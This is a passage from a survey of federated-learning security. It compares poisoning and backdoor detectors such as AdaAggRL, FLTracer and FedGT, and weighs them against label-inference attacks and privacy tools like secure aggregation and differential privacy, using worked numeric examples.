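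The server combines the scores using TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and learns from the rewards. In each round, TD3 chooses a weight for each score and a cut-off between 0 and 1. A client's total is the weighted sum of its four scores, and the server rejects clients whose total is at or below the cut-off times the highest total. The reward is the fall in the global model's loss.

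The example below uses made-up scores and omits a rescaling step. The stability weights are 0.5 for the current–past similarity, 0.2 for each of the two global similarities and 0.1 for the reconstruction score. The global weights are 0.4 for each global similarity and 0.1 for each of the other two scores.

| Client | Reconstruction | Current–past | Current–global | Past–global | Total, stability weights | Total, global weights |
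|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Honest specialist | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Malicious | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the stability weights remove the malicious client and keep the specialist, while the global weights do the reverse. Wang and colleagues expect the program to learn to rely less on the global similarities when data are very uneven. But the program learns from the loss averaged over all clients, and removing one specialist may barely change that average. The server also can't measure this loss directly, so it trains the program in a simulated federation that includes malicious clients. This training may not carry over to attacks missing from the simulation.

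AdaAggRL also penalises clients for repeated rejections. The server keeps a counter $h$ for each client, adding one when it rejects the client and subtracting one, to a minimum of zero, when it accepts the client. It then divides an accepted client's weight by $\lambda^h$. If $\lambda$ is 2, a client with three rejections in a row gets a quarter of its normal weight the next time it is accepted, then half, then all of it. This penalty is much milder than FedREDefense's permanent expulsion, so a false positive does less harm. The printed formula doesn't rescale the remaining weights, which would shrink the whole global model whenever the server rejected or penalised a client, but an implementation can easily correct this.

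### AdaAggRL's results

The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random in each of 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues used four attacks. Inner product manipulation makes the average update point away from the true gradient. Local model poisoning is the Fang attack from the FedREDefense tests. Explicit boosting scales up an update that teaches the model wrong answers. In the fourth attack, the attacker simulates a federation and uses reinforcement learning to find the most damaging updates.

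The table shows AdaAggRL's final accuracy in percent. Each number in brackets is the best result among five other defences: Krum, the median, clipping, clipping followed by the median, and FLTrust. In the skewed version of MNIST, half of each digit's examples went to one group of about ten clients.

| Dataset | Explicit boosting | Inner product | Local model poisoning | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
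| MNIST, even | 96.6 (96.0) | 96.6 (96.5) | 96.4 (96.2) | 96.6 (73.0) |
| MNIST, skewed | 96.1 (94.9) | 96.2 (95.8) | 96.0 (94.1) | 95.6 (49.0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.1 (81.5) | 84.0 (83.4) | 84.0 (83.9) | 83.4 (63.0) |
| EMNIST | 88.2 (87.8) | 88.1 (88.3) | 87.8 (86.8) | 87.9 (24.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5 (72.4) | 75.0 (73.6) | 75.8 (73.1) | 75.3 (64.5) |

Against the first three attacks, the best alternative was always within three points of AdaAggRL, and clipping did slightly better than AdaAggRL against inner product manipulation on EMNIST. However, no single alternative did well in every case. FLTrust came closest, but it reached only 57.9% on CIFAR-10 under explicit boosting and requires the server to have clean data.

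AdaAggRL's large advantage is against the learned attack, but the test favoured it. The attacker first learned to beat the other defences. AdaAggRL then trained against this attacker, the attacker adapted to AdaAggRL, and AdaAggRL trained again before the final measurement, so the attacker never adapted to the final version of the defence. The other defences' scores may also be imprecise. Four of Krum's five results under this attack, including 15.63% and 3.12%, match multiples of 1/32, which suggests they came from very few test pictures.

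On skewed MNIST, AdaAggRL kept working under local model poisoning and explicit boosting with up to 90% of clients malicious, which majority-based methods can't do. The current–past similarity doesn't depend on what other clients send. But when most clients are malicious, the global data would come mostly from attackers, so it is unclear how the two global similarities remained useful.

AdaAggRL took 1.65 seconds per round on MNIST and 7.20 on CIFAR-10. These times are 21.4% and 50.1% above the average of the five other defences, though that average includes Krum, which was slower than AdaAggRL. AdaAggRL took 55% longer than median aggregation, the fastest method, on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10.

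Honest clients' dummy data also stayed more stable than malicious clients' in a test with film reviews, where the server compared numerical representations of text instead of images. In this test, Wang and colleagues measured only the similarities, not whether AdaAggRL protected the model.

### FLTracer's four features

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, designed a defence against both untargeted attacks and backdoors. Its server doesn't reconstruct any data. It extracts four features from each update:

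- the sign of every parameter change
- the rank of every parameter change among the clients in the round
- the changes in the output layer
- the changes in the earlier layers, which turn an input into features.

The ranks prevent a few large changes from hiding many small ones. If one client's changes are the highest for thousands of parameters, it stands out even if each change is only slightly higher than the next highest client's.

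For each of the first three features, the server reduces the data to one number per client. It scores each client by dividing the client's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and rejects clients that score above 2.5. If five clients have the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 9. The median of those distances is 1, so the last client scores 9/1.4826, or about 6.1, and the server rejects it.

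These three checks compare clients only with others in the same round, and the server rejects a client that fails any of them, even if its behavior has been consistent across past rounds. Client 9, the only one with rare classes in the earlier example, might fail the output-layer check in every round.

### Checking for a changed task and changed data

FLTracer uses history only for the earlier layers. In an image network, these layers contain many small filters that detect patterns such as edges. For each filter, the server scores how unusual a client's change is compared with the other clients' changes, so each client gets a list of scores for each layer.

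The server first checks whether the client seems to be learning a different task from the other clients. For each layer, it computes the correlation between the client's scores and the median scores. Zhang and colleagues observed that backdoors tend to affect the deeper layers, so the server looks for correlations that fall with depth. Correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three layers look normal, while 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 make the client a candidate for rejection. A client also becomes a candidate if no layer has a positive correlation. If any correlation is close to −1, the server rejects the client without looking at its past.

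Honest clients with very unusual data can show the same patterns, so the server next checks whether a candidate's data seem to have changed. For each layer, it subtracts the client's average scores in some earlier rounds from its current ones, which gives a list of distances $D_k^t$ for client $k$ in round $t$. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities that change over time, predicts what these distances should be:

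$$\hat D_k^t = F_1 D_k^{t-1} + F_2\,G^{t-1} + H \circ \Omega_k + W$$

Here $G^{t-1}$ is the previous global model, $\Omega_k$ is the effect of the client's dataset, $W$ is noise, and $\circ$ means multiplying the two lists item by item. The server fits all the coefficients separately for each client, using three rounds of updates.

The server rejects a candidate if the actual distances differ suspiciously from the prediction, for example if the gaps grow in deeper layers. If the prediction is 0.1 for each of three layers and the actual distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A specialist whose data haven't changed should have gaps near zero, so the server clears it. Rejection applies only to the current round.

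### FLTracer's detection rates

In most tests, the server picked 10 clients per round, and 10% to 20% of all clients were malicious. The labels were moderately skewed ($\alpha=0.5$), except in the phone-motion dataset HAR, where each client was a real person. The table gives average percentages over 33 combinations of untargeted attack, dataset and model, and over 24 combinations with backdoors. DnC, a competing method, removes the updates farthest out in the direction in which the updates vary most.

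| Defence | Untargeted: attackers detected | Untargeted: false positives | Backdoors: attackers detected | Backdoors: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 31.8 | 32.5 | 83.2 | 25.4 |
| FLAME | not tested | not tested | 47.7 | 29.3 |
| DnC | 74.2 | 22.7 | 85.9 | 18.3 |
| FLTracer | 95.2 | 3.0 | 99.1 | 2.3 |

FLTracer did worst against wrong labels on CIFAR-10, where it detected 67.5% of attackers with one network and 75% with another. It took 8.7 seconds per round in the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, compared with 5.0 for DnC and 1.2 for FLAME.

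When each client held only one CIFAR-10 class, FLTracer still detected 94% of backdoor attackers, with a false positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 27.8% for DnC. At $\alpha=0.5$ FLTracer detected all of them, but the paper reports the false positive rates inconsistently. One table lists 0.22% for FLTracer and 2.33% for DnC, while another swaps the two numbers. A third table also lists 2.33% for FLTracer, so that figure is probably correct, which would mean DnC had fewer false positives in this case.

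With skewed CIFAR-10 data and no attackers, FLTracer rejected 8% of honest clients, or nearly one of the ten in each round. The check that uses history rejected 1.7%, and the other three rejected between 1.8% and 3.3% each. Average accuracy was 84.7% with FLTracer and 84.4% without it. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that very unusual updates harm the model, but they don't report how the model performed on the rejected clients' data.

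It is also unclear how much the history check contributes. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, false positives rose from 6.8% to 14.7% for one backdoor attack but fell from 2.3% to 0.8% for another. Removing it changed nothing for sign-flipping. The check can only clear candidates, so removing it should not reduce false positives. The fall may be due to chance differences between runs.

### Attackers with a steady past

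A client that sends poisoned updates from its first round leaves the server no clean updates from that client to compare them with. Many tests avoid this problem by starting the attack late. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), for example, all clients behave honestly during a warm-up phase, and the server then looks for sudden changes in the losses they report. FLTracer's main backdoor tests started the attack after the model had converged, in most cases at round 200.

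AdaAggRL's results show that steady attackers are a real problem. Under explicit boosting, malicious clients' dummy data could stay consistently far from normal, which gave them a high current–past similarity. The defence became much weaker when Wang and colleagues removed the two similarities to the global data. So AdaAggRL can catch these attackers, but only by comparing clients with the global data, which also puts specialists at risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attackers whose dummy data are stable, and suggest designing such attacks as future work.

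AdaAggRL's short memory makes this easier for the attacker. A client that switches from clean to poisoned data gets one low current–past score. The next time the server picks it, its past data is already poisoned, so the score can recover.

FLTracer handles early attacks by dropping the history check and rejecting every candidate. With this change, a backdoor attack that began in the first round succeeded 14.0% of the time and reduced accuracy by 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that backdoors are hard to plant early because the model is still changing quickly, and that malicious updates stand out more then. But rejecting every candidate removes the protection the history check was meant to give honest clients with unusual data.

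An attacker could also increase the share of poisoned data gradually. FLTracer adjusts $\Omega_k$ for clients it considers honest, so a slow enough change could shift what the server treats as normal. None of the adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested did this. The most successful one left out the backdoor changes in layers where the task check would have flagged them, and reached a success rate of 27.1% after 100 rounds.

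Comparing a client with its own past should work well against attackers who poison only in some rounds. *STAR-FL* (2026) keeps a running average of each client's past updates, measures how closely the new update matches it, splits the clients into two clusters, and flags the smaller one. A client that poisons in every round could still match its own average.

### New clients and changing data

A new client has no history, so AdaAggRL cannot compute two of its four scores, and FLTracer needs three rounds of updates from the client before it can make a prediction. The delay is short when the clients are ten hospitals that all take part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, a client needs about 30 rounds on average to take part three times. With 80,000 phones and 100 per round, as in the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a phone takes part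 about once every 800 rounds, so most phones would have little or no recent history.

If the server accepts clients with no history, an attacker can start again under a new identity, but rejecting them until they have one would exclude honest newcomers. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which compares updates with a baseline of previously accepted updates. If this baseline covers all clients, the server can use it to judge a newcomer, but one with rare data could again look suspicious.

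An honest client's data can also change. AdaAggRL assumes that each client's dataset is fixed, although its short memory also helps an honest client whose data change once, because the new data soon become the past it is compared with. FLTracer allows for gradual change, and Zhang and colleagues tested this with pictures from real driving. The clients trained on daytime pictures for 200 rounds, then added pictures taken at dusk, and 100 rounds later added night-time ones. The attackers started their attack when the clients added the dusk pictures. FLTracer blocked the backdoor, and the model performed about as well as it did without an attack.

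In that test, however, all clients received the new kinds of pictures at the same time, so the server could still compare the clients with one another. A harder case would be one hospital opening a new department and treating different diseases while the others stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues accept that FLTracer may reject honest clients after such an abrupt change, because they consider it more important to keep poisoned updates out.

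FedMAST turns off decisions that depend on its historical baseline when the clients in a round are collectively far from that baseline. This avoids rejecting every client when a change affects them all, but attackers who made up most of a round might also be able to turn off those decisions.

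## The conflict with client privacy

Every detector described so far needs access to individual updates, and most estimate something about the client's training data from them. If the client is a hospital and the classes are diagnoses, its label distribution shows what share of its patients has each disease. Hospitals that join a federation to keep patient records private may not want the server to know this either.

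According to *Fed-Listing*, such an estimate could expose, for example, how many of a hospital's scans show tumours or which product lines dominate a retailer's sales.

### Label inference as an attack

Fed-Listing trains an inference model for graph neural networks on simulated federations. The server follows the protocol, but it needs labeled data similar to the clients' data. In the tests, it had 20% of each dataset. It divides these data among the simulated clients evenly, at random or very unevenly.

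The table gives the total error for ten clients and 50 rounds, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Cora, PubMed and Citeseer are networks of research papers, and Amazon Computers is a network of products that people buy together. Dai and colleagues' method is the same baseline as in the tests with virtual clients. The last column is the error from guessing an equal share for every class.

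| Dataset (classes) | Random split: Fed-Listing | Random split: Dai et al. | One class per client: Fed-Listing | One class per client: Dai et al. | One class per client: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (7) | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| PubMed (3) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Citeseer (6) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| Amazon Computers (10) | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

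Fed-Listing is accurate on random splits. The paper says that it also consistently beats the baselines when each client has a single class, but the older method did better on PubMed and Citeseer, and on Citeseer Fed-Listing did no better than guessing equal shares for every class. These results are somewhat reassuring for single-class clients who want privacy, but they are a problem for detection because these are the clients a server most needs to judge correctly.

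A server that interferes with training can estimate the labels much more accurately. In the attack by Cheng and colleagues, the server saves the global model before sending out the shrunken copy described earlier. After estimating the labels, it discards the round's result and restores the saved model, so only one round of training is lost. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true label distributions (1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.999 on six datasets with 4 to 70 classes, even though clients trained for five local epochs.

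Clients may notice that the model has suddenly shrunk. A malicious client that noticed could train on clean data for that round, which also limits the trick's value for detection.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation prevents these attacks, at least in their basic form, by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), writes the message from client $i$ as

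$$\delta_i + K_i \bmod p, \qquad \sum_i K_i = 0$$

where the mask $K_i$ combines all of the client's secret numbers. Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 7 and 2, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result ($p = 100$). A and B share the secret number 38, A and C share 91, and B and C share 64.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +38, +91 | 34 |
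| B | 7 | −38, +64 | 33 |
| C | 2 | −91, −64 | 47 |
| Sum | 14 | 0 | 114, which becomes 14 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. But it can't work out the individual updates, because other masks would have produced the same three messages from updates of 12, 0 and 2. A real system masks every parameter this way.

In the earlier ten-client example, the server would receive only the sum of the ten updates, (9, 1, 0.1). Ten identical clients that each sent (0.9, 0.1, 0.01) would produce the same sum, so the server can't identify client 9 as a specialist or trace the 0.1 in the backdoor coordinate to client 10. Without individual updates, DeepSight can't measure each client's output layer, BoBa can't group the clients, and FedInv and FedREDefense have nothing to reproduce. The server can't even clip a scaled update, because it can't measure the length of each one.

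### What the sum still reveals

The sum of the clients' updates contains information about their combined data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary client can use it to estimate how many others have examples with a certain label. The attacker trains the global model on its own examples of each class and measures how the output-layer weights change. On MNIST, training on a digit raised that digit's weights by about 3.00 on average, and training on another digit lowered them by about 0.25.

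Suppose ten clients have four digits each, or 40 client–digit pairs. If $x$ clients have the digit 7, the total change in the weights for 7 should be about $3x - 0.25(40-x)$. A total of 9.5 gives $x = 6$.

In tests with 10 of 100 clients per round, the estimate was within one client of the truth in 91% to 100% of rounds, depending on the dataset, model and label. But on the ten-class datasets, always guessing four clients would have been that close about two thirds of the time, because each client had three to five main labels. The attacker also needs examples of every class and a rough idea of how many clients take part and how many labels each one has.

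The estimate doesn't identify the clients that have the label, but the label itself is sometimes enough to identify them. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, a sign of that disease in the sum reveals that the hospital took part. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest using the same method to detect poisoning, by treating the poisoned data as an extra label that only attackers have. The server could then detect an attack, but it would need to know what the poisoned data look like, and it still wouldn't know which clients to exclude.

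Sums from several rounds can identify individual clients if different clients take part each time. Suppose each client has a fixed score, and the server sees a total of 3 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. Their scores must then be 2, 1 and 7, respectively. Real updates change from round to round, so Kerkouche and colleagues use many rounds and estimate the values that fit best. They recover only a few numbers per client, chosen to reveal a certain property, which is more reliable than reconstructing whole updates.

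They used this to determine whether a client's data included a particular example and to identify clients carrying out untargeted attacks. The clients can't detect this because the server only has to follow the protocol and keep records. The server also needs to know who took part in each round and have some data of its own to learn which numbers to look for. The method requires the group of clients to change between rounds. If the same ten hospitals take part in every round, every sum has the same ten unknowns, and the server can't separate them. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) has the related goal of ranking participants by data quality instead of sorting them into honest and malicious.

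A malicious server can recover each client's labels from a single round. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the server sends every client a slightly different model, in which one layer outputs the same numbers for any input. The server then knows in advance which features and predictions each client's output layer will produce.

For example, suppose the output layer has one feature, which the server has fixed at 1 for client A and 2 for client B. For some class, the clients' bias gradients are $a$ and $b$, so their weight gradients are $a$ and $2b$. The server receives only the sums, say $a+b=-0.2$ and $a+2b=-0.1$, and solves for $a=-0.3$ and $b=0.1$. Because it also knows the predictions, the count formula from the section on label recovery gives exact counts.

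The attack recovered 100% of labels on all five datasets and changed only 128 parameters in two of the networks. However, it assumes that clients take a single gradient step per round and that the number of clients is at most one more than the number of features. Clients could also expose it by comparing the models they received. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that cryptographic checks can prevent a server from manipulating the model this way, so they consider passive attacks the more realistic threat.

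### Clipping and noise

Clients can also obscure their updates before sending them, usually with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example or client can affect what others see. To do this, they clip the updates and add random noise.

Clipping alone hides little about a client's data. If the client with seven examples of class A, two of B and one of C shrinks its update to half its length, the count formula gives 5.2, 2.7 and 2.2. The estimated counts are more even, but their ranking is the same. Rieger and colleagues proved that clipping doesn't change DeepSight's output-layer measures.

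Noise can also have little effect on label inference. Cheng and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well at every noise level they tried, because it adds up all the weight gradients of a class. If a class has 400 weights with similar gradients, their sum is about 400 times larger than a single gradient, while independent noise grows only about 20-fold.

Having clients randomly change some labels before training worked better, because the server then accurately recovered the distribution of the changed labels, which differed from the true one. This creates a new problem for detection, since the server would have to distinguish an honest client's random changes from an attacker's flipped labels.

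In the Fed-Listing tests on Cora, increasing the noise reduced the model's accuracy from 70.1% to 47.3%, and the attack failed only at the highest noise levels. Sending only the largest changes in each update was a better compromise. The attack was weakest when clients sent about half of the changes.

These results suggest that light noise would leave many detectors working but would also leave the labels exposed. DeepSight may be more sensitive to noise because it adds up absolute values, so positive and negative noise don't cancel. In the earlier ten-class example, the malicious client had energies of 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and only the 10 exceeded the threshold. If noise raises every energy by 5, all ten exceed it, and the attacker's labels look as varied as any other client's.

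Rieger and colleagues write that differential privacy has no impact on DeepSight. But their proof covers only clipping and scaling. In their noise experiment, only the malicious clients added noise, so it doesn't show what happens when honest clients add noise to protect themselves.

The server can instead add the noise after averaging. This doesn't change the detector's input, but it protects clients only from people who see the global model, not from the server. In small federations, either choice can noticeably reduce the model's accuracy because there are few updates to average out the noise. Kerkouche and colleagues give this as a reason companies hesitate to use differential privacy.

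### Running the detector out of the server's sight

The detector can also run on the individual updates without anyone seeing them. In secure multi-party computation, each client splits its update into shares and sends one to each of two or more servers. A client with an update of 5 might send 72 to one server and 33 to the other. The last two digits of their sum are 05, but each number looks random by itself. The servers can add up shares separately, but they have to exchange many messages to multiply or compare values. They can also recover the updates if they secretly pool their shares.

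*FLAME* (2021) compared a private version of its defence with the ordinary one. They made almost the same decisions, but the private version was up to three orders of magnitude slower. With 100 clients and the word-prediction model, one round took about six hours. *FLAME* calls this acceptable because phones are often offline and cause delays anyway. But in the DeepSight tests, the word predictor trained for 5,000 rounds before the attack began, which would take about three and a half years at this speed.

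DeepSight would probably be harder to run this way than FLAME, because it has to feed 60,000 random inputs to every client's model, while FLAME mainly compares updates with one another. Rieger and colleagues leave making DeepSight compatible with secure aggregation to future work. The inversion-based methods would be harder still, since they train on artificial data for each client.

Secure hardware is faster. It provides a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Clients encrypt their updates so that only this environment can decrypt them, and it releases only the filtered average. *FLAIRS* (2023) builds such an environment on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, and reports that the detector adds negligible computing time. The prototype runs FLAME, but the design can also run other defences. Clients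 have to trust the chip's maker and the program instead of the server's owner.

With either technique, the server could receive only the new model and a verdict on each client. Even a verdict can reveal something about a client's data. If DeepSight rejects a hospital in every round, the server can guess that the hospital treats few diseases. If the server could choose its own tests, it could also test whether a client has plenty of class A, then class B, and so on, and rebuild BoBa's whole table from the results. The clients would therefore need to agree on the detector in advance. A wrongly rejected client would also find it hard to appeal, because nobody could look at the evidence.

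In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) propose a compromise based on group testing, a method laboratories use to reduce the number of tests by mixing samples. The server uses secure aggregation within small, overlapping groups of clients and tests each group's sum for signs of an attack. In one of their examples, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the other. If only the first group tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared and clients 1 and 4 are suspects. If both groups test positive, all five clients are suspects, even though client 2 may be the only attacker.

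Overlapping groups can leak more than separate ones. If the server knew the sum of the updates from clients 1, 2 and 3 and the sum from clients 1 and 2, it could subtract the second from the first to get client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the level of privacy depends on the smallest number of clients that any combination of the sums can isolate. In the five-client example that number is three, so each client has as much privacy as in a secure sum of three clients.

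The experiments used a moderate number of clients, such as 15, and tested only data poisoning. The approach works best when attackers are rare, because several attackers can contaminate every group. A single client with specialized data could also make its groups look suspicious.

### When another client is the spy

Inspecting updates can also protect privacy. *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) considers a malicious client that wants to see what other clients' data look like. The client uses the global model to train an image generator for a class missing from its own data, and sends manipulated updates to improve the generator.

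Their defence, InferGuard, computes the coordinate-wise median $\delta_{\text{med}}$ of all updates and averages only those that satisfy

$$\lVert \delta_k - \delta_{\text{med}} \rVert \le \lambda \lVert \delta_{\text{med}} \rVert$$

With ten clients, one of them malicious, InferGuard reduced the similarity between generated and real MNIST images from 0.53 under plain averaging to 0.22, where 1 means identical. On photographed house numbers, the similarity fell only from 0.62 to 0.53. When the attacker kept its model close to the global one, the MNIST similarity was 0.48 with InferGuard and 0.50 without it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as some remaining robustness, but the difference is small.

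Like other defenses, InferGuard can reject specialists. In the ten-client example, the median is (1, 0, 0), and client 9's distance from it is 1.41. The server would accept client 9 with the MNIST setting of $\lambda = 2$ but reject it with the traffic-sign setting of $\lambda = 1.2$. It would accept client 10, the attacker, with either setting. InferGuard also assumes a trustworthy server that sees every update, so it could not protect clients from one another under secure aggregation.

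### Whether to trust the server

Rieger and colleagues argue that DeepSight offers as much privacy as ordinary federated learning because it also averages the updates, which hides individual contributions in the global model. This is true for anyone who sees only that model. The server does see individual updates, but it receives nothing more than it would under plain averaging, where it could already estimate the labels. Many later designs also give the server individual updates. For example, FedMAST, which *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* described in September 2026, needs them along with a permanent pseudonym for each client.

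The opposing view is that ordinary federated learning is the wrong standard. Kerkouche and colleagues call secure aggregation an indispensable part of any federated learning protocol, even though their own attack shows its limits. If clients have to trust the server not to analyse their updates, they lose much of the reason for keeping their data local. A detector also makes a possible privacy violation routine, because the server infers information about clients' data in every round. Methods that track clients over time must also store some of this information. A pseudonym may not protect a hospital that can be identified as the only one treating a certain disease.

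The case for a trusted server is strongest when there are few clients and the label distribution isn't very sensitive. Studies of gradient inversion found that reconstructing individual pictures from realistic updates is difficult, so the main risk may be that the server learns the proportion of each label in a client's data. Ten hospitals that already publish how many patients they treat for each disease would lose little, and they could agree by contract on what the server may compute and store. Competing drug companies might consider the same proportions a trade secret. Phone users are in a weaker position than either, since they can't negotiate with the server's operator or check what it does with their updates.
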